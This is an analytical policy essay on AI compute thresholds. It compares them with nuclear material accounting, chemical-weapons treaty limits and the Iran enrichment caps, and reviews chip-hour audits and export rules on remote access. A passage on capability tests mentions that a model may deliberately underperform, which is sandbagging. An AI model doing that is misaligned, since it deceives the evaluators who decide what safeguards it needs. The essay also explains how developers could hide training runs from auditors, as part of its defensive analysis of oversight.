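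Predicting what a given amount of compute will produce is also difficult. Hooker found that scaling laws were much worse at forecasting particular abilities than at forecasting loss, but a regulator worried about bioweapons needs to forecast abilities, often years ahead.

The executive order's separate threshold for biology shows how a compute threshold can fail. It set a lower limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. xTrimoPGLM exceeded that limit sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that such models were more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower limit by keeping biological data below half of the training data. The rules did not specify how to treat a product that chains together several models that are each below the threshold.

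Hooker accepts that fixed thresholds work for some things, including speed, blood alcohol and birth weight. Hooker argues that this is because many such quantities follow a bell curve and change little over time, whereas the compute used for AI models is heavily skewed and changes fast. The bell curve probably doesn't matter, since stocks of plutonium don't follow one either, and the IAEA's 8 kg figure works because the amount needed for a bomb stays much the same. A compute threshold lacks that stability if Hooker is right about how quickly the relationship between compute and risk changes.

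The essay proposes keeping thresholds but changing how they are set. Each year, regulators would rank models on a risk index that includes compute and capability tests, and examine the top 5–10%. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60% of median income. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on the essay, also recommends thresholds that change over time, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP. But a percentile only compares models with each other, so if half of all new models were dangerous, examining the top tenth would miss most of them.

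Some of the essay is now out of date. Hooker complained that the American threshold applied only to future models, but by May 2026 three models had passed 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 81 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028 and 165 would exceed the European one, and warned that regulators would have too many to deal with. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds in 2024, according to Transformer, but the state adopted one the following year.

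Hooker's warning about what happens after pre-training has proved more accurate. OpenAI's o1 substantially outperformed GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions after extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. California's law includes reinforcement learning in its compute total but counts every operation equally, so the total still understates the effect of this training.

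### What each critic concludes

| Critic | Do nuclear controls suit AI? | Can a compute threshold work? |
|---|---|---|
| Afina and Lewis | No; IAEA-style inspection would not work | Not discussed |
| Horowitz and Kahn | No | They doubt that chip controls can stop AI from spreading; they don't discuss reporting thresholds |
| Klyman and Piliero | Mostly no | Limits on compute can restrict who builds the best models |
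| Stewart | Not a good model | Not discussed |
| Hooker | Not discussed | Probably not with a fixed number; a moving threshold within a wider index might |
| thedavidsj | No | Strict chip control is too dangerous; some export controls and customer checks are justifiable |

None of these authors argues that every compute threshold must fail. *Beyond the threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer by claiming that compute governance has structural faults that moving the threshold cannot fix. Its first example is DeepSeek-R1, which reached high capability at a fraction of the usual cost. The essay still credits compute governance with strengths.

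Most of the critics want other kinds of regulation. Horowitz and Kahn say that AI governance is not doomed, and prefer standards bodies and existing regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero borrow from a Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet ships gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that states could give notice of large training runs. Such a rule would have to define "large", so their alternative to the nuclear model may well contain a compute threshold.

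The critics are right that the success of nuclear thresholds doesn't show that compute thresholds will succeed. Whether they can justify the bolder conclusion depends on their premises about consumption, better methods and copying. The points about general-purpose use and continuous value don't settle those premises. The premise about better methods matters most for existing laws, because if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls fast enough, even a threshold that only triggers a report will miss dangerous models.

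## The case for using compute only as a first filter

A third position is that compute is a poor measure of danger, but that the threshold should be kept for a narrower purpose. Like a rule about thiodiglycol, a compute rule would set a number and impose some duties on whoever exceeds it. But exceeding the number would only mean that someone should examine the model more closely, and the findings would determine what the developer may do with the model.

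Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as a first filter, partly in reply to Hooker, whose essay in their view paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for. They conclude that because compute is only loosely tied to risk, it should trigger only fairly inexpensive and reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. Expensive or irreversible duties should wait for a better measure. A developer might also have to guard the weights closely from the start, but could relax that if the tests went well. They think most AI law should ignore compute, since hiring software, for example, can discriminate however small it is.

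### Why compute comes first

Compute's main advantage as a filter is that a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins, so a regulator can learn about the model in time to ask for better security during training. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is done.

Capability tests have other weaknesses as a first step. They take a lot of work, researchers disagree about which ones to use, and a test that finds no dangerous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer can pick tests that make its model look safe, and a model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

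Training cost also rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. These are optimistic 2024 figures that cover only the final run, not salaries or failed attempts. Even at those prices, a threshold at either level spares university departments and most small firms.

Their claim that compute is hard to game needs more qualification. A developer gains little by cutting training compute if its methods stay the same, because the model will be weaker. But developers can change their methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs. Developers can also use creative accounting to stay under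 the threshold. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist compare this to the way many people split large payments into smaller ones in response to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000.

Regulators could in principle verify a developer's reported compute, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can estimate a customer's compute without seeing its data or code. In practice, regulators mostly have to take the developer's word. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check reported compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert working group, warns that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and a great many decided it didn't.

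### Compute, capability and risk

If compute is used only to select models, another criterion is needed to determine what happens to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold, each with a different purpose.

| Threshold | What it measures | When the answer is available | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as an estimate | Select models for closer study |
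| Capability | What the model can do in tests | During and after training | Decide which safeguards the model needs |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Only as a very rough estimate so far | Help decide where to set the capability thresholds |

Risk thresholds are common in older industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. So the nuclear industry has thresholds on harm as well as on kilograms of material, and they serve different purposes.

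In principle, decisions should be based on risk thresholds, because risk is what people actually worry about, but nobody can reliably estimate the risks of an AI model. There is little historical data, the possible harms vary widely, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds mostly indirectly. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of a terrorist acquiring a biological weapon by more than some small amount, then work out which abilities would push the chance past that limit and test for those.

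The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, takes much the same view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that compute thresholds are "at best used as an initial filter". It reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in companies' own safety frameworks, and calls them an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. However, the companies set these capability thresholds themselves. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but regulators have hardly begun to do so.

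### Two models and one filter

Suppose a law sets a filter at 10^25 FLOP and requires a capability test for every model above it.

A company might train a model with 150 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, mainly for translation. By the formula for training compute, this would take 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The company would notify the regulator and test whether the model can help people make weapons or break into computers. If it can't to any worrying degree, the special duties would end, and the false alarm would have cost the company some money and taken some weeks. The EU's AI Act allows a developer above the threshold to try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

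Another company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on the same amount of text, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fourteenth of the threshold. After a little further training on virology data, the model gives competent help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The company doesn't have to notify anyone or run a test. Improving the test wouldn't help, because no one is applying it to this model.

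The difference shows up in a simple product:

share of dangerous models caught = share above the filter × share of those that the test detects

If 80% of dangerous models are above the filter and the test detects 90% of those, the system catches 72%. A perfect test would raise that to 80%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the system can never catch a larger share of dangerous models than the filter does. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that a filter can miss harmful small models and catch harmless large ones, but not that later testing corrects only the second mistake.

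Dangerous small models already exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical weapons agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

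Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also raise more false alarms. At 10^23 FLOP, it would include the 8-billion-parameter model, along with more than 200 models that had already passed that level when the article was written. Each false alarm may be easy to correct, but a regulator handling hundreds would have less time for the serious cases. Even then, some specialised models need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

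Some people now consider even the European figure too low. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers while helping the richest labs. How much that matters depends on what the threshold triggers, because a licence requirement could put a startup out of business, while a notice and a round of tests would only be a nuisance.

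A better remedy for the missed models is a second way to bring them under regulation, such as the European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. The AI Act sets up a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to candidates, which helps when somebody notices the model. Heim and Koessler add that other laws partly cover specialised models. This is probably the best answer for a tool like MegaSyn, but it is less convincing for a small general-purpose model that turns out to be good at virology.

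### Compute as evidence in court

Compute could play the same modest role without any AI statute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and suggests that courts might treat training compute as one piece of evidence among several. In a negligence case, a judge has to ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that had used an enormous amount of compute would find it harder to claim that it never expected the model to be very capable. If the developer had publicly promised to match its security to its models' abilities, the amount of compute might also help to show how much security it was obliged to provide.

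Regulators could use compute in a similar way. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration might treat a large change in training compute as a hint that a medical device's software has changed enough to need another review, though the article describes this as speculative. The amount of compute would not decide the outcome in any of these cases, so a court or agency could still consider an explanation.

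### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing regulation on which company made a model instead of how much compute went into it. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. The developer's duties would apply to everything it does with AI.

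Some critics accept proxies in general, since the law uses them constantly, but think training compute is a bad one and getting worse. One example they cite is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many of the best models of the day at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in those subjects within months.

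They also expect persistent trouble over what to count. Rules would have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count an experiment that had no effect. If a model goes on learning while people use it, training never ends. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, perhaps a small model built to that design should count too. A legislature can settle all of these questions, but each state might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them under the threshold.

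Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a safe product can suddenly become risky because of something else the bank does, so regulators supervise the bank. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve the pill, because it doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

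They don't think a direct capability trigger would solve the problem either. If finding a dangerous ability brought a developer under the law, the developer would have a good reason not to look for one. That incentive is weaker under the filter approach, because a developer above the compute threshold has to run the tests anyway. The Center for Data Innovation nevertheless wants Congress to commission a capability-based definition that changes with the technology.

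Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long treated related companies as one, and so few firms spend this much that the split would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the leaders, a problem for which they write that "we do not have any very good answer". A billion-dollar threshold would miss the developer of the 8-billion-parameter virology model, just as a compute filter does. It might well miss more developers, since a company could train a model well above 10^25 FLOP for far less than $1 billion.

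*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes a related criticism of thresholds based on company size, which can miss a small firm with a very influential model, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending avoids the second problem, but someone still has to choose the dollar amount, just as someone has to choose the number of operations for a compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets much lower figures of $100 million in a year, with at least $5 million on a single model.

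The two approaches combine easily, as in California's SB 53, which uses both compute and revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a compute trigger for company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. Such a trigger also suits SB 53's purpose, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy.

### When the quantity is the offence

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses one tonne as a threshold for two different purposes. For thiodiglycol, it only triggers a declaration. But a country breaks the treaty if it holds more than a tonne in total of the chemicals on the treaty's strictest list, which include mustard gas and nerve agents, even if it wants them only for research or for testing gas masks.

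Consumer law has prohibitions of this kind too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in any part of a children's product that a child can reach. A manufacturer can't sell toys that exceed the limit, even if it shows that no child has fallen ill. Other rules on materials are filters. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and studies the site thoroughly only if it does.

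Prohibiting nerve agents by quantity makes sense because half a tonne is always less dangerous than a tonne of the same agent. But less compute doesn't always mean a less dangerous model, as the translation and virology models show. A ban on training above a set number of FLOP would therefore block harmless models and permit some dangerous ones.

Some proposals would nevertheless use compute to determine what is allowed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions plans to ban training above an upper compute threshold, with exceptions such as an international consortium working on safety.

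Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold, so that it affects fewer people by mistake. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does the reverse, since its outright ban starts below the European filter. They believe a single missed model could kill everyone, which would justify stopping many harmless ones. Supporters of a filter assume there will be time to correct most mistakes.

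## Whether compute is consumed or held

A threshold, whether used as a first filter or a ban, is of little use if nobody can check whether a developer has crossed it. Checks on plutonium rely on the material persisting. Because computing operations don't persist, critics of the comparison conclude that the main tool of nuclear inspection has no equivalent for compute.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

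Outside a reactor, plutonium changes only through radioactive decay, which happens at a known rate. Otherwise, the amount in a building can change only if somebody brings some in or takes some out. Operators therefore keep accounts much as a bank does, and at the end of each period they calculate a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

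A store that begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg should end it with 530 kg. If inspectors find only 521 kg, 9 kg is missing, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity.

These accounts are central to the system. As Baker explains, inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple.

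A shortfall is evidence of diversion because it has few innocent explanations. Someone may have misread a scale or miscopied a number, or some of the material may be stuck in the pipes or have left with the waste. Once inspectors have ruled these out, the material must be somewhere it shouldn't be. In April 2005, the accounts of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England showed a shortfall that turned out to be a real loss, though not a theft. Engineers sent a camera into a sealed cell and found that a broken pipe had leaked about 83 cubic metres of acid, containing some 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium.

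Real accounts never balance exactly, though. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to separate the plutonium, so its operators must measure liquids in tanks and estimate how much plutonium arrived in the fuel. In January 2003, the Japanese government acknowledged that the accounts of its plant at Tokai were short by 206 kg of plutonium. That was about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977, and about 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed most of it to waste, decay and poor estimates, and later put the unexplained remainder at 59 kg. In 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium at a fuel factory on the same site had turned out to be stuck inside the equipment, much of it as dust.

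This problem is worse at large plants. Japan designed its newer plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1%, which is roughly what inspectors expect at such plants, would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A yearly balance alone would have to show a shortfall of about 260 kg before anyone could be confident that it wasn't just error. The IAEA makes up for this with cameras, seals and more frequent balances. Any system for checking compute should be compared with this imperfect accounting rather than with exact measurement.

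### Why operations leave no stock

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and it is over once a chip has performed it. Nobody can store it, seize it at a border or find some of it missing from an inventory. There is therefore no closing stock from which to calculate a material balance.

Chip time can't be saved. If nobody uses a chip for an hour, that hour of computing is lost.

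Unused computing time cannot be stored, which helps a regulator in one way. A country with a small enrichment plant can run it for ten years and stockpile the product, but a company cannot save this year's idle chip-hours for a very large training run next year. Unless it buys more chips, the chips it has now limit how much it can compute over the next six months, however little it used them before.

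Developers can also save a half-trained model, and they regularly store copies of the weights during training so that they can resume after a crash. Each copy preserves the work so far, but an inspector can't read the amount of compute from the file. Its size shows the number of parameters, which is only one of the two factors in the formula for training compute. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would fill 800 gigabytes after either 1 trillion or 15 trillion training tokens, although the second version took 15 times as much compute. Tests would show that the second version was better, but they would give only a rough idea of how much more compute it had taken.

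### Chips as centrifuges

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a FLOP should be compared to the work that centrifuges do, rather than to a gram of uranium. In a footnote to their appendix on uranium, Sastry and colleagues compare a single chip to a single centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, which makes the training data the material passing through the plant.

That work has its own unit. A centrifuge spins uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride, so that the slightly heavier atoms of uranium-238 drift outwards and the gas nearer the centre contains a little more uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. One machine achieves very little, so a plant connects thousands of them. The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting they have done in total:

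SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and T are the masses, in kilograms, of the uranium feed, the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, and f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an equal mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the share of either one grows beyond half.

For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. The usual published figure for the enrichment this requires is about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). The formula gives about 5,400 SWU if the plant starts with natural uranium, of which it would need roughly six tonnes, and the leftover uranium contains 0.3% uranium-235.

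Separative work has the same features that are supposed to make compute different. Nobody can store it, and an hour that a centrifuge sits idle can't be recovered. Electricity companies buy it much as customers buy cloud computing, supplying their own uranium and paying an enrichment company per separative work unit. Yet governments have counted separative work for decades, because it largely determines breakout time. So the fact that training uses up operations doesn't by itself make compute impossible to regulate.

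But the comparison with centrifuges has two weaknesses. First, an inspector can calculate the separative work done in a plant by weighing and analysing the uranium that enters and leaves it, but cannot calculate the compute used to train a model from the model's weights. Second, centrifuges in an enrichment plant are used only for enrichment, while the chips that train a model can also be used to answer customers' questions. The number of chips therefore gives a much looser estimate of training than the number of centrifuges gives of enrichment.

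### The two limits in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six major powers shows how a government can regulate capacity as well as material. It limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium), enriched to no more than 3.67%. It also limited enrichment to 5,060 working centrifuges of Iran's oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years.

Enriching uranium to 3.67% takes nearly three-quarters of the work needed for a bomb. A country that already has about 840 kg of it needs only around 1,500 more separative work units (SWU) for one significant quantity, much as someone who starts from a published model can skip most of the training. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium and about 10,000 centrifuges running. At roughly 0.9 SWU per machine per year, those centrifuges could have done the remaining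 work in two months. American officials estimated two to three months.

The same arithmetic shows why the negotiators wanted both limits:

| Situation | Work still needed for one bomb | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large stock, 10,000 centrifuges | 1,500 SWU | 2 months |
| Large stock, 5,060 centrifuges | 1,500 SWU | 4 months |
| 300 kg stock, 10,000 centrifuges | 4,400 SWU | 6 months |
| 300 kg stock, 5,060 centrifuges | 4,400 SWU | 12 months |

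The last row matches the breakout time of about a year that the US government wanted. The estimates leave out the time needed to rearrange the machines, but they show that neither limit alone would have achieved that breakout time.

The deal specified the type of centrifuge because newer machines could do several times as much work. A rule that counted chips would similarly have to specify the type of chip.

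Executive Order 14110 briefly gave American law its own threshold on capacity, a reporting rule for computing clusters. According to Sastry and colleagues, the rule covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had sufficiently fast connections between machines. The order also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run, but it had no equivalent of the limit on Iran's stock.

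Inspectors could measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium precisely enough to detect a small excess, but no measurement of a trained model could reveal a similarly small excess of compute. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran exceeded the deal's stock limit the following summer. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had 205 kg of enriched uranium, about 2 kg more than the deal allowed.

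### Yearly flows in chemical law

Chemical law is a more direct precedent for counting something that gets used up. The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol applies to the amount a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to in the next one. The treaty defines consumption as converting a chemical into another through a reaction. A plant that consumed two tonnes in one of those years still has to be declared, even if it has none left when inspectors arrive.

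The threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals on the same list: 100 kg for PFIB, a toxic gas that forms as a by-product in making some plastics, and 1 kg for BZ, a drug that armies developed to incapacitate enemy soldiers. For chemicals with very large civilian markets, the treaty counts only production, with a threshold of 30 tonnes a year. One of these is phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Factories often use phosgene almost as soon as they make it, because it is dangerous to store or move, so a rule based on stocks would miss most of the world's supply.

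Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold no more than one tonne of nerve agents and the other chemicals on the strictest list at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne of them in any year. Without the annual limit, it could use up a tonne every month and replace it.

| What a rule limits | Materials | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride in Iran | Possible for chips, but not for operations |
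| Amount produced or used | One tonne of thiodiglycol in a year | 10^26 FLOP for one model |
| Capacity | 5,060 centrifuges in Iran | 10^20 operations per second in one cluster, under the revoked US order |

A training threshold is fairly similar to the thiodiglycol rule, but the chemical rule counts a plant's total over a year, while the AI laws count the compute used for each model separately. A developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and never reach the American threshold, although it would have used nine times the threshold in total. A plant that processed ten 900 kg batches of thiodiglycol in a year would have to report them.

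A chemical inspector also has more evidence to use. The plant has bought raw materials and sold products, and a chemist can calculate how much product those materials should yield. The equivalent records for compute are mostly about chips and how long they ran.

### How much training a cluster could hide

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, is right at the reporting limit in the old executive order. Chips never reach their rated speed throughout a training run, because they wait for data, for each other and for repairs. If they achieve 40% of it, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes:

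10^26 / (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

That is about 69 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip available or in use for one hour.

An inspector who knows only how many chips the company has can calculate an upper bound on what they did:

maximum compute = chips × hours × speed

Over a full year, this gives an upper bound of 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, about 32 times the American threshold. The bound therefore can't rule out that this site crossed the threshold, as it could for a small enough site.

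If the company declares two training runs of 10^26 FLOP each and another 5 × 10^26 for serving customers, its declared total falls about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP short of the upper bound. At 40% of rated speed, the chips could have performed only about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP altogether, so most of the gap consists of operations that never took place. The gap therefore proves almost nothing, whereas a gap of that proportion in a plutonium store would be a scandal.

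The remaining 5.6 × 10^26 operations could be idle time or five secret training runs. This figure is also very sensitive to the assumed efficiency. If the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed instead of 40%, it would fall to 4 × 10^26. That difference is larger than the compute used by a training run at the threshold, and an honest engineer could easily misjudge efficiency by five percentage points.

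The upper bound is conclusive in only two cases. If it is lower than the threshold, the company can't have trained a model above the threshold on those chips in that period. If it is lower than the compute the company declares, the declaration is wrong. Otherwise, the difference between the upper bound and the declared compute is the most training the company could have hidden. That is a reason to look more closely, but not evidence that the company hid any.

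A suspicious rival might not recognize the distinction. Sastry and colleagues warn that large investments in compute could push other countries to invest more if there is no openness about how the compute is used. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for a larger American arsenal.

### Keeping accounts of chip-hours

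Accounts in chip-hours avoid arguments about how efficiently a chip ran. An auditor can then ask the company to explain what every chip was doing:

chips × hours = hours declared for each use + idle hours

This equation always balances, because a developer can record any otherwise unexplained hours as idle. This is the most important difference from a nuclear account, where stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall. A developer can hide a training run by recording its hours as "idle" or "customer service", so the auditor has to check whether the labels are true.

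The chips themselves are different, because they don't disappear after use. The number of chips a company has at the start of a period, plus purchases, minus sales and scrapped chips, should equal the number it has at the end. The nuclear accounting method works almost unchanged for chips, and a missing chip is evidence that someone has moved, lost or stolen it.

Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of cutting-edge AI chips. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the records for signs of diversion. Each chip would need an identity that is hard to forge. One idea is to use tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint, but how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. A factory might also make unregistered "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues think this is unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could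 monitor the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which gives a detailed plan for the other half of the accounts, how the chips are used. It proposes that each leading AI company record every job that runs on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the record would also include the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the record would identify the agent.

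The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as equivalent H100 hours, because a newer chip does more computation in an hour. Then it would sort the jobs by purpose. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle. Idle compute includes spare machines, broken machines and new equipment that isn't in use yet.

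A public report, verified by an outside auditor, might appear every two weeks. It would include the conversion rates for different chips, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. This is similar to nuclear accounting, where the operator reports, an inspector checks the report, and both expect the numbers to be slightly off.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors need to verify a company's whole inventory of chips as well as its records. Otherwise, the company could give them accurate records for the chips they know about and do its forbidden training on others. A chip registry would help, but it wouldn't cover chips the company rents unless their owners also report who is using them.

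Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, the error in the 100,000-chip cluster would be 53 million chip-hours a year, or about three-quarters of a run at the American threshold. The 7% of idle time in their example would be nearly enough for a full run. A company with a million such chips could hide seven runs a year within the 6% error.

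A 1% error at a nuclear plant like Rokkasho equals ten significant quantities, so the proposed compute accounts aren't obviously worse, relative to their own thresholds, than the accounts nuclear inspectors already use. But the nuclear figure is based on decades of measurements, while the compute figure is an estimate for an untested system.

### Checking what the chips did

Cloud companies' billing records already contain some of the evidence an auditor would need. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few aspects of AI that outsiders could verify now or soon.

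Training and inference also leave different traces. According to Sastry and colleagues, a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model usually reads data stored nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from data centres where nobody was trying to fool the software. A company could disguise training as other work, and researchers had not systematically tested how well the software would detect it.

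Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that measurements of the current flowing into a chip could expose training disguised as permitted work.

Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that can track FLOP, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat. The paper cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

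One of the designs it describes would come close to making FLOP something that can be held in a stock. Each chip would hold an allowance of computation, which would fall as the chip worked, and the chip would need authorisation for more. A regulator could then issue operations in advance, check how many were left and refuse to supply more. The security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. There is no working prototype yet, so the design could apply only to future chips, not to the millions already in data centres.

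### Renting compute across borders

Rented compute creates a problem for export controls, which developed around things that cross borders. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends its code and data there and gets a trained model back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. In January 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even if shipping them to that customer would have required a licence.

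The US government began to close this gap in 2026. A January rule in the Federal Register required applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, along with users whose parent companies are headquartered there. A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

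The November rule does this by regulating the chips instead of treating every rental as an export. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

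The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Running at 40% of their rated speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for a single model.

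Like the limit on Iran's centrifuges, this is a threshold on capacity, and it ignores how long the customers use the chips. A data centre could provide 700 H100s to Chinese companies for two years without reaching it, but providing 7,000 for one month would far exceed it, even though the first arrangement supplies more than twice as many chip-hours. A limit on chip-hours would treat the two more consistently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's total chip-hours, without looking at the customer's code or data, and issue a warning as the total approaches a threshold.

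The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance their work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one large service among several buildings. It also applies when a data centre first uses its chips for permitted customers and later switches them to Chinese ones. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, though, a customer might still be able to avoid it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected companies. Each company's records would look harmless, and only someone who could combine them would see the total.

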